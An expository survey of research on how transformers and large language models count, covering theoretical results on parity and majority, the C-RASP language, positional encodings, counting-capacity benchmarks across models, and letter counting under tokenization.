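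Majority is less sensitive to single flips. In a random string of 999 digits, the two counts typically differ by about 30, and only about 5% of strings have a margin of one, where a single flip can change the answer. The average over the string is usually about 1/√*n* from a tie, and this gap shrinks much more slowly than 1/*n*.

Hahn's limit applies to confidence, not accuracy, because a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.5001 is still correct. He explains that proving equally strong limits on accuracy for softmax attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. He proved such a limit for hard attention, where each head reads only the highest-scoring position, by showing that fixing a small share of the digits in the right way makes the output independent of nearly all the others. But the same argument shows that hard attention can't compute majority either,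 so it can't explain why the two tasks differ in practice.

### A parity transformer whose confidence fades

Chiang and Cholak showed that perfect accuracy on parity is possible by writing down the weights of a two-layer transformer. It has no causal mask, and a special token at the start of the string serves as an anchor. Let *n* be the number of tokens including the anchor, *k* the number of 1s, and *i* a token's position, counted from 0:

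1. Each token's input includes two position entries. One is *i*/*n*, and the other alternates between +1 and −1 from one position to the next.
2. An attention head averages evenly over all tokens, which gives *k*/*n* and, from the anchor, 1/*n*.
3. At each position, the feed-forward layer compares *i*/*n* with *k*/*n*. It outputs 1/*n* at position *k* and 0 everywhere else.
4. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even positions. The difference between their outputs is positive if *k* is odd and negative if *k* is even.

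The model converts the count into a position and then reads off whether that position is odd. For even *n*, the size of the final output is

2 tanh(c)/n²,

where *c* sets how strongly the two heads prefer their positions. Since tanh(c) is always below 1, larger attention weights can't raise the output above 2/n². With *c* = 1, the probability of the right answer is 0.504 for *n* = 10, 0.50004 for *n* = 100 and 0.5000004 for *n* = 1,000. Chiang and Cholak ran the model on strings of up to 1,000 digits, and it made no errors.

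Layer normalization can restore the confidence. If the output is a small number *s*, an added layer can produce the vector (*s*, −*s*, 0, …, 0). Normalization divides this vector by its standard deviation, so the result depends only on the sign of *s*. Implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Chiang and Cholak use 0.00001, so one normalization without a learned gain can magnify a value by at most 1/√0.00001, or about 316, which is far too little for an output of 0.0000015. In their tests, normalization with this constant gave higher confidence than no normalization, but confidence still fell as inputs got longer.

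The weights in this construction are the same for all lengths, but the input *i*/*n* depends on the length of the whole string, which isn't available in advance to a language model that reads from left to right. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes this dependence with a three-layer construction. Its main formula gives the right sign only if the string contains at least one 1. The first layer therefore also computes 1/(2*n*) − *k*/*n*, which is positive only if there are no 1s, and the third layer outputs the larger of the two values. In exact arithmetic, one set of weights can therefore solve parity at every length.

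### Parity at fixed precision

Chiang and Cholak's comparison of *i*/*n* with *k*/*n* needs more digits of precision as the string gets longer. In bfloat16, numbers between one half and 1 are 1/256 apart, so some neighbouring values of *i*/*n* round to the same number once *n* exceeds 256.

Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, prove that a transformer with a causal mask, no positional encoding and a fixed number format cannot compute parity, or any count modulo a fixed number, at all lengths, whatever its depth, width or number of heads. Their proof treats attention as two running sums, one of the weighted values and one of the weights. With limited digits, a sum of positive numbers eventually stops growing. In bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Once the sum of the weights has stopped changing, repeating the same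 input also brings the other sum to a fixed value. After that, another 1 no longer changes the output, although it should reverse the answer to parity.

Their theorem also excludes majority, because it limits these models to tasks that a finite-state machine can solve, and such a machine would need a separate state for every possible lead of 1s over 0s. So the theorem doesn't explain why majority is easier to learn. In float32, with all weights equal to 1, the sums stop growing only at about 16.8 million, so this kind of rounding can't explain errors on 40-digit strings either. The proof also doesn't apply to models with a positional encoding.

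### A programming language for counting

A better account of the difference comes from C-RASP, a small programming language that Yang and Chiang (2024) introduced in *Counting Like Transformers*. A program runs at every position *i* and can check which token is there. It can count the earlier positions (including *i* itself) where some condition holds, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". The final result at the last position is the answer. Majority takes three lines:

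- ones(*i*) = number of positions *j* ≤ *i* with a 1
- zeros(*i*) = number of positions *j* ≤ *i* with a 0
- majority(*i*) = zeros(*i*) < ones(*i*)

On the string "01101" the program gives:

| Position *i* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ones(*i*) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| zeros(*i*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| majority(*i*) | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Yang and Chiang prove that every C-RASP program has an equivalent transformer with a causal mask, softmax attention and no positional encoding. The model starts each string with a special token and stores a count *C* at position *i* as *C*/(*i* + 1), because attention computes averages. If the first five symbols are three 1s and two 0s, it stores 3/6 and 2/6 at position 5. The fractions have the same denominator, so the model can compare them without converting either back to a count. Majority, the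 task of deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, therefore avoids the inversion of 1/*x* that makes exact counting resource-intensive. The program and weights don't change with length.

Programs can also count the results of comparisons, which takes another attention layer. For example, a program can check whether brackets match by counting the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far. The brackets match if that count is zero and the input has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

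Parity doesn't fit this scheme. A program could check whether the number of 1s equals 1, 3, 5 and so on, but it would need 50 checks for strings of up to 100 digits and more for longer ones. Rumelhart and colleagues' network has the same limitation, since it needs another unit for each added digit.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) connects C-RASP to training. It proves that transformers generalize to longer inputs on any function that a limit transformer, an idealized model for inputs of unlimited length, can compute. It also proves that every program in an extended version of C-RASP has an equivalent limit transformer. Programs in this version can use some positional information, such as whether an index is odd. This is enough to solve parity on a string of only 1s, but if the string also contains 0s, the index no longer gives the number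 of 1s.

The paper's experiments compare tasks that simple finite-state machines can solve and that transformers can express. Trained models' success on longer inputs depended on whether C-RASP could express the task. This is good evidence that length generalization can be predicted from whether a short counting program exists for the task, but not from whether suitable weights exist.

However, the guarantee describes an idealized form of learning. As *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, the theory shows that a sequence of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs converges to the same algorithm. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds this algorithm from strings of at most 20 digits. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) still calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive account its authors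 know of, but lists several open problems. It analyses two variants of C-RASP more precisely and obtains a polynomial result, though only in terms of the strings' compressed form.

### Counting properties beyond C-RASP

C-RASP can compare sums of counts but can't multiply one count by another. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, prove that softmax transformers can do this too, even without a positional encoding or a mask. Their method multiplies by averaging. As an example, take the question whether a string contains no more b's than the square of the number of a's. For "aaabbbbb" the answer is yes, because 5 is less than 3² = 9:

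1. An end marker brings the length to 9 tokens. Even attention gives 3/9 for the a's, 5/9 for the b's and 1/9 for the end marker.
2. The feed-forward layer keeps the value 3/9 at every a and sets it to 0 at all other tokens.
3. A second attention layer averages the result over all nine tokens, which gives 3 × (3/9)/9 = 9/81.
4. In the same way, the model multiplies the share of the b's by the share of the end marker, which gives 5/81.
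5. The difference is 4/81. It is positive, so the answer is yes.

Each further multiplication requires another attention layer. The end marker again serves as an anchor, because multiplying by its share gives all the terms the same denominator. As with majority, the model never has to recover a count from a fraction.

Models that average evenly in this way and have no position information still can't compute parity. In a row of a's, parity changes with every added letter. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere can change sign only a finite number of times, so a fixed set of polynomials can't keep matching parity as the row grows. Chiang and Cholak avoid this limit by using a position entry that alternates forever.

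The number of digits the multiplications need grows slowly with the length of the text. This is compatible with another theorem by Yang and Chiang, that every transformer with fixed-precision numbers has an equivalent C-RASP program.

To see whether training finds such solutions, Sälzer and colleagues trained small models without positional encoding to decide whether the number of b's is at most the number of a's to the power *k*. They used 500,000 strings of up to 500 letters, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and tried 1 to 5 layers with 1, 2 or 4 heads each. The table gives the best accuracies, along with the number of a's that a string needs for the answer to be yes, which follows from the definition:

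| *k* | Accuracy up to 500 letters | Accuracy at 501–1,000 letters | a's needed at 501 letters | a's needed at 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 251 | 500 |
| 2 | 99% | 94% | 22 | 32 |
| 3 | 99% | 96% | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 99% | 97% | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 99% | 96% | 4 | 4 |

Sälzer and colleagues conclude that models can efficiently learn properties beyond C-RASP. Their theorem shows that models can express such properties, but their experiment is weaker evidence that models can learn them. For *k* = 5, the task at the longer lengths is to check for at least four a's, which C-RASP can express. Even for *k* = 2, a rule that requires 27 a's regardless of length would misclassify only some strings with 22 to 31 a's. The models could therefore reach high accuracy with an approximate threshold.

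The first row is majority, with ties counted as yes. The threshold rises with the length of the string, so the model can't just check for a fixed number of a's. The model was right on 95% of strings up to twice the trained length, which is good but not exact. A model that estimates the share of a's to within a few percent could reach the same score by failing only on strings where that share is close to half.

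### What training finds

Chiang and Cholak also tried to train a model for parity. They gave it the same number of layers and heads as their own construction, and the same position entries, so a perfect solution was available. It failed to learn the task, as did models with many other settings. Part of the reason is that the weights have to be precise. If the weight that computes *k*/*n* is 1.01 instead of 1, the model treats a string with 100 ones as if it had 101, and its answer reverses. As this weight moves away from 1, the error rises and falls so rapidly that the gradient is little help in finding the right value. In majority, the same 1% error would change the answer only when the numbers of ones and zeros are close.

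Training worked better on the simpler task of deciding whether the first digit is a 1, but the solution didn't carry over to longer strings. Models were trained on strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 digits and tested on strings of 1,000, and those trained on 10 digits did hardly better than guessing. If the difference in attention scores between the first token and the others stays fixed, the first token's share of attention shrinks as the string grows. A head that gives 90% of its attention to the first of 10 tokens, and splits the rest equally, gives only 7.5% to the first of 1,000 tokens with the same scores.

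The position encoding also affects how well a solution carries over to longer inputs. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models from scratch, with three random seeds per setup, on ten tasks, including parity, sorting and adding up digits modulo 10. For most tasks, they trained on inputs of length up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. Nearly all the models did well at the lengths they were trained on. On longer inputs, models without a positional encoding and models with T5's relative biases ranked best, ALiBi came in the middle, and RoPE and the sinusoidal encoding did poorly. These ranks are averages over very different tasks, so they show which encodings interfere least with longer inputs, but not whether a model with the best encoding can count. Letting the models write out intermediate steps helped consistently only on addition.

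Kazemnejad and colleagues later trained three larger models, with about a billion parameters each, on computer code in sequences of 1,024 tokens. With RoPE, prediction error rose sharply beyond that length, while the models with ALiBi or no position encoding still predicted well up to almost twice that length. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the original tasks, all three performed identically. The task inputs were much shorter than the code sequences, so an input could be longer than any fine-tuning example and still have only positions the model had already seen. This makes it hard to compare small models trained from scratch with pretrained language models.

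Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, reach a different conclusion about positional encoding. They trained several kinds of networks to count and found that transformers need positional embeddings to count beyond the training range. Both findings could be true, because a ranking over ten tasks can favour models without an encoding even if counting needs one. For instance, in a row of identical items with no start token, a model without positions has no information it could use to count.

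Traditional recurrent networks had no difficulty with Chang and Bisk's counting tasks. Such a network applies the same update at every token, so once it has learned to add one, it can keep doing so. Modern recurrent designs generalized much worse. This result is relevant to current hybrid models, although the study predates most of them. The recurrent layers of Kimi K3, for example, decay and overwrite older entries instead of adding up identical items.

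### Removing softmax and layer normalization

Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023), in *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, changed the architecture instead of the encoding. Their input is a grid of coloured cells, and for each cell the model has to output how many cells have the same colour (always 0 for black). They trained one-layer models on grids of up to 6 × 6 cells and tested them on larger ones. These were the accuracies after rounding, in percent:

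| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 | 12 × 12 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.5 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 27.4 | 30.8 |
| No softmax or layer normalization | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with normalization after attention | 99.97 | 98.5 | 80.9 | 46.0 | 33.8 |
| The same, with normalization after the feed-forward layer | 97.5 | 75.5 | 40.5 | 28.0 | 34.1 |

The successful model gives every cell of the matching colour a weight of about 0.23 and all other cells a weight of about 0. The weights of three matching cells therefore add up to about 0.7, which a final linear layer multiplies by about 4.3 to give about 3. The same weights work for any number of cells, which agrees with Shaffy and colleagues' later analysis of attention without the division.

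Comparing the first two rows doesn't fully isolate the effect of layer normalization, because the successful model also has a simpler feed-forward layer, a single linear map. The last two rows isolate it better because they change only layer normalization. Both models count almost perfectly at the trained size but fail on larger grids. Ouellette and colleagues found the same problem in a network that only had to reproduce its input. When they trained it on numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 and tested it on numbers between −1 and 1, the typical error was about 0.34 with layer normalization and 0.009 without it.

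So layer normalization helped Chiang and Cholak's parity model but harmed these counting models. Only the sign of the parity model's output matters, and rescaling doesn't change it. In the counting models, normalization preserves the count only in the vector's direction, and an encoding that works for counts up to 36 may not work for larger ones.

Ouellette and colleagues say that the architecture of standard transformers prevents them from learning to count in a way that generalizes. Their experiments support this only for one layer and one task, since an anchor or positional information would provide another way to recover a count. They also argue that deeper models can't count indefinitely by adding one item per layer, because they run out of layers. In their experiments, removing softmax and layer normalization does produce a counter that generalizes, but large models rely on normalization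 for stable training. The study doesn't test whether a large language model would still learn language without it.

### Changing the attention scores or the position labels

Less drastic remedies leave the architecture mostly unchanged. Chiang and Cholak multiply all attention scores by ln *n*, where *n* is the input length. If one token's original score is *c* higher than each of the others, it then gets *n*^c times the weight of any other. With *c* = 2, it receives about 99% of the attention at 100 tokens and 99.9% at 1,000. On the task of checking the first digit, models with this change answered perfectly on 1,000-digit inputs at every training length tested, including 10 digits. When models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens translated longer ones from English to Vietnamese, the change raised their BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 11.4 to 12.4.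 It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same range of lengths.

The scaling helps a model select tokens in long texts, which is one part of counting. Yehudai and colleagues' method of attending only to matching tokens needs a growing score gap. The scaling provides that gap, but the model still has to convert 1/*k* into *k*. Heads that average evenly don't change, because equal scores multiplied by the same number stay equal. The scaling alone therefore doesn't produce a count or solve parity.

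Randomized positions avoid unfamiliar position vectors on longer inputs. During training, a text of 20 tokens receives 20 increasing labels from a much larger range, such as 17, 58 and 203 for the first three tokens, instead of 1 to 20. A text of 500 tokens can later use labels from the same range, all of which the model has already trained with. The labels still show the order of the tokens, so randomization can help with many tasks that depend on order, up to the largest label. But the difference between two labels no longer gives the number of tokens between them, so a model can't read a count from the labels and has to compute it some other way. The alternating entry in Chiang and Cholak's parity model would also stop working, because neighbouring tokens could both have odd labels.

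Other position labels follow the structure of a task. In the sum 482 + 57, for example, a designer can give 2 and 7 the same label because both are units, and 8 and 5 another because both are tens. The model can then add longer numbers by matching labels in the same way, provided it has trained with enough labels. These labels suit addition but have no obvious use in counting the nouns in a sentence. For a task such as counting the 1s in a string, the corresponding labels would number the 1s as 1, 2, 3 and so on. The last label would be the answer, so the program that assigns the labels would already have done the counting.

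CoPE is more general, because the model learns which tokens advance the position. But Golovneva and colleagues tested it only on counts up to 10, so their results don't show that it can count past the range it has learned.

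## How far can current language models count?

Small models trained only on counting tasks usually fail on sequences longer than those in their training data. Large language models are trained on far more text, but they also miscount. In tests by Dai and Fan, half of the models could not reliably count more than about 50 identical items, and the best one reached 627. Newer models are much better at counting letters in words than earlier ones, whose failures attracted much attention.

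### Measuring counting capacity

Dai and Fan gave each of 205 models a row of a's separated by commas and asked for the number of a's as a single integer. They started with one item and added one at a time, up to 3,000, asking one question per length. The models had no tools. Testing stopped early once a model was clearly wrong more often than right. Only the exact number counted as correct, so a model that estimated the length would get almost no credit. They tested many models both with and without reasoning (text that a model writes before its final answer), which gave 296 measurements in total.

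The first wrong answer is a poor measure of the limit, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model was right again at some greater length. Dai and Fan therefore define counting capacity as the length at which exact answers stop being the majority. For each possible cut, their fit assigns an accuracy p₁ above one half to the lengths up to the cut and an accuracy p₂ below one half to the lengths beyond it. It then chooses the cut with the highest log-likelihood,

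c₁ ln p₁ + w₁ ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + w₂ ln(1 − p₂),

where *c* and *w* are the numbers of correct and wrong answers on each side, and p = c/(c + w).

Suppose a model is right at lengths 1 to 3 and 5 to 7, and wrong at 4 and at 8 to 12. A cut after 7 gives an accuracy of p₁ = 6/7 up to the cut and p₂ = 0 after it, and this record then has a probability of 0.057. A cut after 3, just before the first error, gives a probability of 0.003, so the capacity is 7. A boundary is accepted only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than ln *n* over a fit with a single accuracy for all *n* lengths. The gain here is 5.4, which exceeds ln 12 ≈ 2.5.

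Repeated scans mostly agree. Dai and Fan rescanned the region around the boundary five times in nine models whose sampling randomness users can't switch off. The standard deviation was between 0.7% and 6% of the capacity. Some single scans still differed from the others by 20 to 30%, so a capacity of 89 is not meaningfully lower than one of 96.

The wrong answers are also distinctive enough to identify a model. Dai and Fan scanned eight Claude model names that a reseller offered and got nearly identical answers from all eight, with capacities of 460 to 480, although the catalogue capacities of the advertised models ranged from 92 to 622. The operator later confirmed that a single model was behind all the Claude names.

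### An abrupt limit

When a measurement ended because the model gave wrong answers, rather than because it ran out of output budget, the boundary was always far below 3,000 items. The median was 50. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with reasoning had the highest capacity, 627.

Accuracy typically falls from 80% to 20% over about a tenth of the capacity. Claude Fable 5, with a capacity of 317, was right at least 80% of the time at 313 items and at most 20% at 345. If a model had a small, independent chance of missing each item, its accuracy would fall much more gradually. With a capacity of 50, it would fall from 80% at 16 items to 20% at 116. The steep fall suggests that something in the model's method stops working at a certain length.

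Dai and Fan compared the capacities with the models' context windows, which are the longest inputs the developers advertise:

| Release year | Measurements | Median capacity | Median context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 35 | 12,288 |
| 2024 | 22 | 27 | 128,000 |
| 2025 | 106 | 44 | 230,400 |
| 2026 | 124 | 56 | 1,000,000 |

From 2023 to 2026, the median capacity rose 1.6-fold while the median context window grew about 80-fold, but the 2023 data include only four models. Since 2024, the capacity has doubled and the window has grown about eightfold, a smaller but still large difference.

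Newer models don't always count further than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620, but Opus 4.7 reached only 156 to 158 and Opus 4.8 only 109 to 133. Their scores on the abstract-reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2 rose over the same releases. Opus 5 reached 179 with reasoning off and 132 with reasoning on. Kimi K3, which has no explicit positional encoding, reached 51 to 54, close to the overall median.

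Larger models tend to have higher capacities, with a correlation of 0.69 among the 103 models whose parameter counts are public. Capacity also correlates with a model's time horizon, a measure of how long a task it can complete, published by the AI evaluation organization METR. That correlation was still 0.74 across 24 models after Dai and Fan controlled for general capability. They suggest that counting tests whether a model can keep a running summary of everything that has happened in a task. But they found the correlation by screening 66 benchmarks, and it's unclear whether capacity improves predictions of the horizon, since adding it to a general capability index raised R² by 0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.30.

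### Errors of exactly 100

Beyond the boundary, many wrong answers are off by the same amount over a range of lengths. Most of these offsets are between one and five items, but larger ones cluster near ±100 and −50. Other answers are round numbers that hardly change with the length of the row, like Gemini 1.5's frequent answer of 100 in the test by Barbero and colleagues.

A model that simply added one for each item would have no particular reason to be off by exactly 100. Such an error is more likely if the count consists of parts, such as a number of hundreds and a remainder, and only one part is wrong. Dai and Fan tested whether the model loses the hundred while writing the number by asking for the answer in different formats. Among the seven model configurations that followed the formats, only Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash made errors of this kind:

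| Answer format | Errors past the boundary | Exactly 100 too low |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | 47 | 32 |
| English words | 62 | 31 |
| Separate digits | 58 | 42 |

For example, the model answered "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297 items. Since the error occurs in all three formats, it probably arises before the model writes the answer. When Dai and Fan asked for only the last digit, the model was right in 233 of 240 cases at lengths up to 479, although its capacity for the whole number in this test was 367. It could therefore determine the count modulo 10 at lengths where its full answer was often 100 too low, much as Zhang and Li's small transformers could give the right class of states without the exact state.

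Gemini 3.7 Flash writes a median of 1,800 reasoning tokens before answering, so it may count in blocks there and lose one. Reasoning text can't be the only source of such errors, because Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model that answered immediately, was exactly ten too low in 11 of its 49 errors with integers and 14 of its 42 with words.

### Symbols and separators

A general counting method should work equally well for any symbol, but capacity can change severalfold when only the symbol or the separator changes. Dai and Fan tried 11 variants on 16 models, including these:

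| Model | a, comma | α, comma | 汉, comma | a, space | a, section sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 370 | 96 | 53 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 214 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 189 | 177 | 219 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 89 | 84 | 69 | 42 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 101 | 84 | 39 | 41 |

Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs (§), while Gemini 3.7 Flash did equally well with both. Within a model, the number of tokens per item explains only about 1% of the variation in how far it counts. This is some evidence that the models don't get the count from the index of the last token, which depends on the number of tokens and not on which symbols they contain.

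Differences between models are much larger than differences between variants. The model accounts for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity (95% interval 50 to 88%), and the variant accounts for 6%. The rest is interaction and noise. These shares depend on which models are compared. Among six open-weight models with similar capacities, the model accounted for only 39% and the variant for 30%.

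### Does reasoning help?

A model that reasons before answering could in principle count a row of any length by numbering the items, as a person with a pencil can. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, after checking the token records to confirm that the setting had taken effect. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many output tokens.

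Some models changed much more than the median. Capacity rose by more than half in seven and fell by more than a third in two. In 16 of the 77 pairs, the reasoning version reached the output limit of 8,192 tokens before it reached a counting boundary. Dai and Fan repeated those scans with a limit of 32,768. DeepSeek V3.2, which counted to 12 without reasoning, then reached at least 80. Across all 77 pairs, however, the median change rose only from zero to one item, and ten of the repeated scans still didn't establish the full capacity.

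Dai and Fan's explanation is that a model can't link its written notes to particular items when the items are identical. It can write "item 40", but nothing in the row shows which "a" that was, so the note doesn't help it find the next one. The same models work reliably for many more steps when each step has its own label. Claude Sonnet 5, with a counting capacity of 89, followed chains of about 300 links from one word to the next. GPT-5.6 Terra, with a capacity of 115, carried out 320 steps of a four-state machine with 97% accuracy.

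The models' written reasoning fits this account. Dai and Fan used a language model to help classify 697 reasoning texts that led to a wrong answer. In 247 of them, the tested model counted its own output instead of the input, for example by writing a numbered list that ran past the end of the row or stopped at a round number. In 434, the final answer did not follow from the visible reasoning. However, some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so the missing steps may exist in the full text.

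Dai and Fan's copying test complicates their explanation. They told two models to copy the row word for word into a tool call, which requires the model to stop at the right item. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied rows of up to 420 items exactly, and Claude Sonnet 5 copied rows of up to 448, five times its counting capacity of 89. If Claude Sonnet 5 could number the items as reliably while copying them, it would count correctly well past 89. Numbering the items might disrupt the copying, but the result suggests that identical items alone don't prevent a model from counting further.

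The prompts also limit the conclusion. All the models received the same instruction to return only an integer, and reasoning ran at medium effort. Dai and Fan report finding no prompt that raised capacity, but they call their evidence narrow. The only changes they tried were switching reasoning on and off and adding as many as 20,000 tokens of neutral text before the task. They didn't tell the models to number the items or count them in groups of ten.

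They also excluded tools. A short program can count the items exactly if it receives the row intact. If the model has to copy the row into the program, copying errors limit accurate counts to a few hundred items. A tool that reads the input directly avoids these errors.

### Words and letters in a paragraph

In ordinary text, the words around an item show where it is, so a model can keep track of what it has already counted. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, asked models to count words or a single character in paragraphs from Wikipedia. They used 20 problems per setting and report pass@5, which conventionally means the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of five attempts. On the longer paragraphs in their main test, the results were:

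| Model | One word | Six words | One character |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, solved nearly every problem. This fits the idea that reasoning helps when a model can attach its notes to distinct words. But DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which also reason before answering, did not do clearly better than the models that answer directly. With only 20 problems per setting, differences of 0.1 or 0.2 could be due to chance, but the gap between o1 and the others is far too large for that. In much longer paragraphs, o1's accuracy on three or more words also fell below 40%.

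Counting a character was harder than counting a word for every model except o1. A common letter can occur dozens of times in a paragraph, so the counts are larger. The model also has to know which letters each token contains, because it doesn't receive the letters separately.

### Letters in a word

Many models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry". GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry", and the model receives only an identifier for each piece. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide, attributes the error to tokenization.

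A model could still count the letters in a word despite tokenization. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a word's letter count is the sum of the counts in its tokens, which for the r's in "strawberry" is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Because the vocabulary is finite, a model could store the letter counts of every token and add them up. An error can therefore come from not knowing a token's spelling or from adding incorrectly. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) proposes a way to separate the two. It compares strings of letters that the tokenizer merges into groups of two to four with the same strings split into one letter per token, so only the tokens change and the correct count stays the same.

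Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, looked for the cause in the errors themselves. They asked eight models for the number of times each letter occurs in 10,000 English words, and counted a word as wrong if any of its letters was wrong. GPT-4o did best, with errors in 17% of the words. Four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters failed on 63 to 74%. (The example in the prompt, as printed, leaves out the t in "strawberry", which may have added some errors.)

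The models rarely reported letters that weren't in the word, so they had some information about its spelling. They mostly miscounted letters that occurred more than once. The correlation between errors and the number of repeated letters was 0.45 to 0.72, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the number of tokens and about zero for the word's frequency. If a letter occurred twice, the error rate was similar whether both occurrences were in the same token or in different ones. Fu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is counting, not tokenization.

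As they mention, their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model always answers 1 for any letter it recognizes, without counting. Most letters in a word occur only once, so such a model would fail mainly on repeated letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports this behaviour in small Gemma and Qwen models, which nearly always gave the same answer, typically 1. Their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing. A model that represents which letters a token contains, but not how often each occurs, would produce the same pattern.

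Giving a model better access to spelling helps it count letters, but doesn't solve the problem. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) adds information about each token's letters to its vector. This changed a model's count of the r's in "strawberry" from 2 to 3 and improved its accuracy on a letter-counting test by 14.8%. In *See the Text* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters read the text as an image, where the letters are visible, instead of as tokens, but its accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 63.8%.

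In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) find a larger role for tokenization on a different task, counting all the characters in a word. They tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. But words with more tokens are usually longer, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of token count from that of letter count.

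Their comparison with random strings of the same lengths is better controlled. Random strings have about 1.9 characters per token, compared with 3.2 for English words, so the model has to infer fewer letters from each token. Across all their tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and random strings were easier in 23 of them. This is evidence that tokenization affects performance, but in most comparisons the effect was too small to detect.

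The conflict with Fu and colleagues may be due to the difference between the tasks. To find a word's length, the model has to add up the exact lengths of all its tokens, whereas counting the r's involves fewer numbers because most tokens contain no r.

### What newer models have solved

Some of these failures are disappearing. *From Tokens To Agents* describes the "strawberry" error as one that models made "until recently". Success on this one famous word is weak evidence of progress, because the correct answer now appears in many texts. The word-length test gives broader evidence. With four worked examples in the prompt and no reasoning, Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters answered correctly 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% of the time. Several models also answered almost perfectly when Larni and colleagues asked whether a word contains a given letter.

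Finding characters by position in a long text is still very difficult for models of this size. *CharBench* (2025) distinguishes such indexing tasks from counting tasks, although a model that doesn't receive characters separately has to count them to find a position. Larni and colleagues gave models documents of 200 to 500 words and asked for the text between two character positions. GPT-OSS-20B, the best model, answered 6.75% correctly when given four worked examples, and no other model exceeded 0.5%. An answer is wrong if either end is off by even one character, so these scores don't show whether the models missed by one character or by hundreds.

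## Do language models hold an exact running count internally?

In a list of identical items, the index of the last token increases linearly with the count, so a probe can return the right count even if the model has not counted anything. A probe given only the prompt's length would have an R² of 1. Many experiments on counting in language models use such lists, and a probe's accuracy on them is equally good evidence that the model represents length.

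Several experimental designs separate the count of items from sequence length. Researchers can mix the target items with distractors and vary the number of targets and the total length independently. They can also fit a probe at one fixed position in many random sequences, so that position gives no information about the count. Interrupting a list can restart the count while the token position keeps rising. Adding text before the list changes each item's position but not the count, although the distance from the start of the list still rises with the count.

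The best evidence for an exact internal count comes from probes at fixed positions, in a small transformer that researchers trained for the purpose.

### Exact symbol counts in a small transformer

Zhang and Li, whose models for permutations often found the right class of states but not the exact state, also trained three four-layer transformers on a task that requires counts. The input is a sequence of up to 100 symbols, each of which is a, b, or one of their inverses a⁻¹ and b⁻¹. After every symbol, the model has to report three numbers:

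- X is the number of a's minus the number of a⁻¹'s.
- Y is the number of b's minus the number of b⁻¹'s.
- Z starts at 0. Each b adds the current X to it, and each b⁻¹ subtracts the current X.

For "aab" the numbers are 2, 1 and 2, and for "aba" they are 2, 1 and 1. Both sequences contain the same symbols, so the model needs the value of X when the b occurs. The trained models got all three numbers right about 98% of the time over positions 17 to 100, and about 93% of the time at position 100.

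Zhang and Li then used linear readouts to recover symbol counts from the output of the first block (one attention layer and one feed-forward layer). At positions 32, 64 and 100, the rounded readouts were correct in 99.22% to 100% of cases. The same kind of readout was right only about 10% of the time on the token embeddings, before any attention, and did no better with shuffled labels. Always guessing the most common count gives a similar score. If the four symbols are equally likely, for example, a given symbol occurs exactly 25 times among the first 100 in 9% of sequences.

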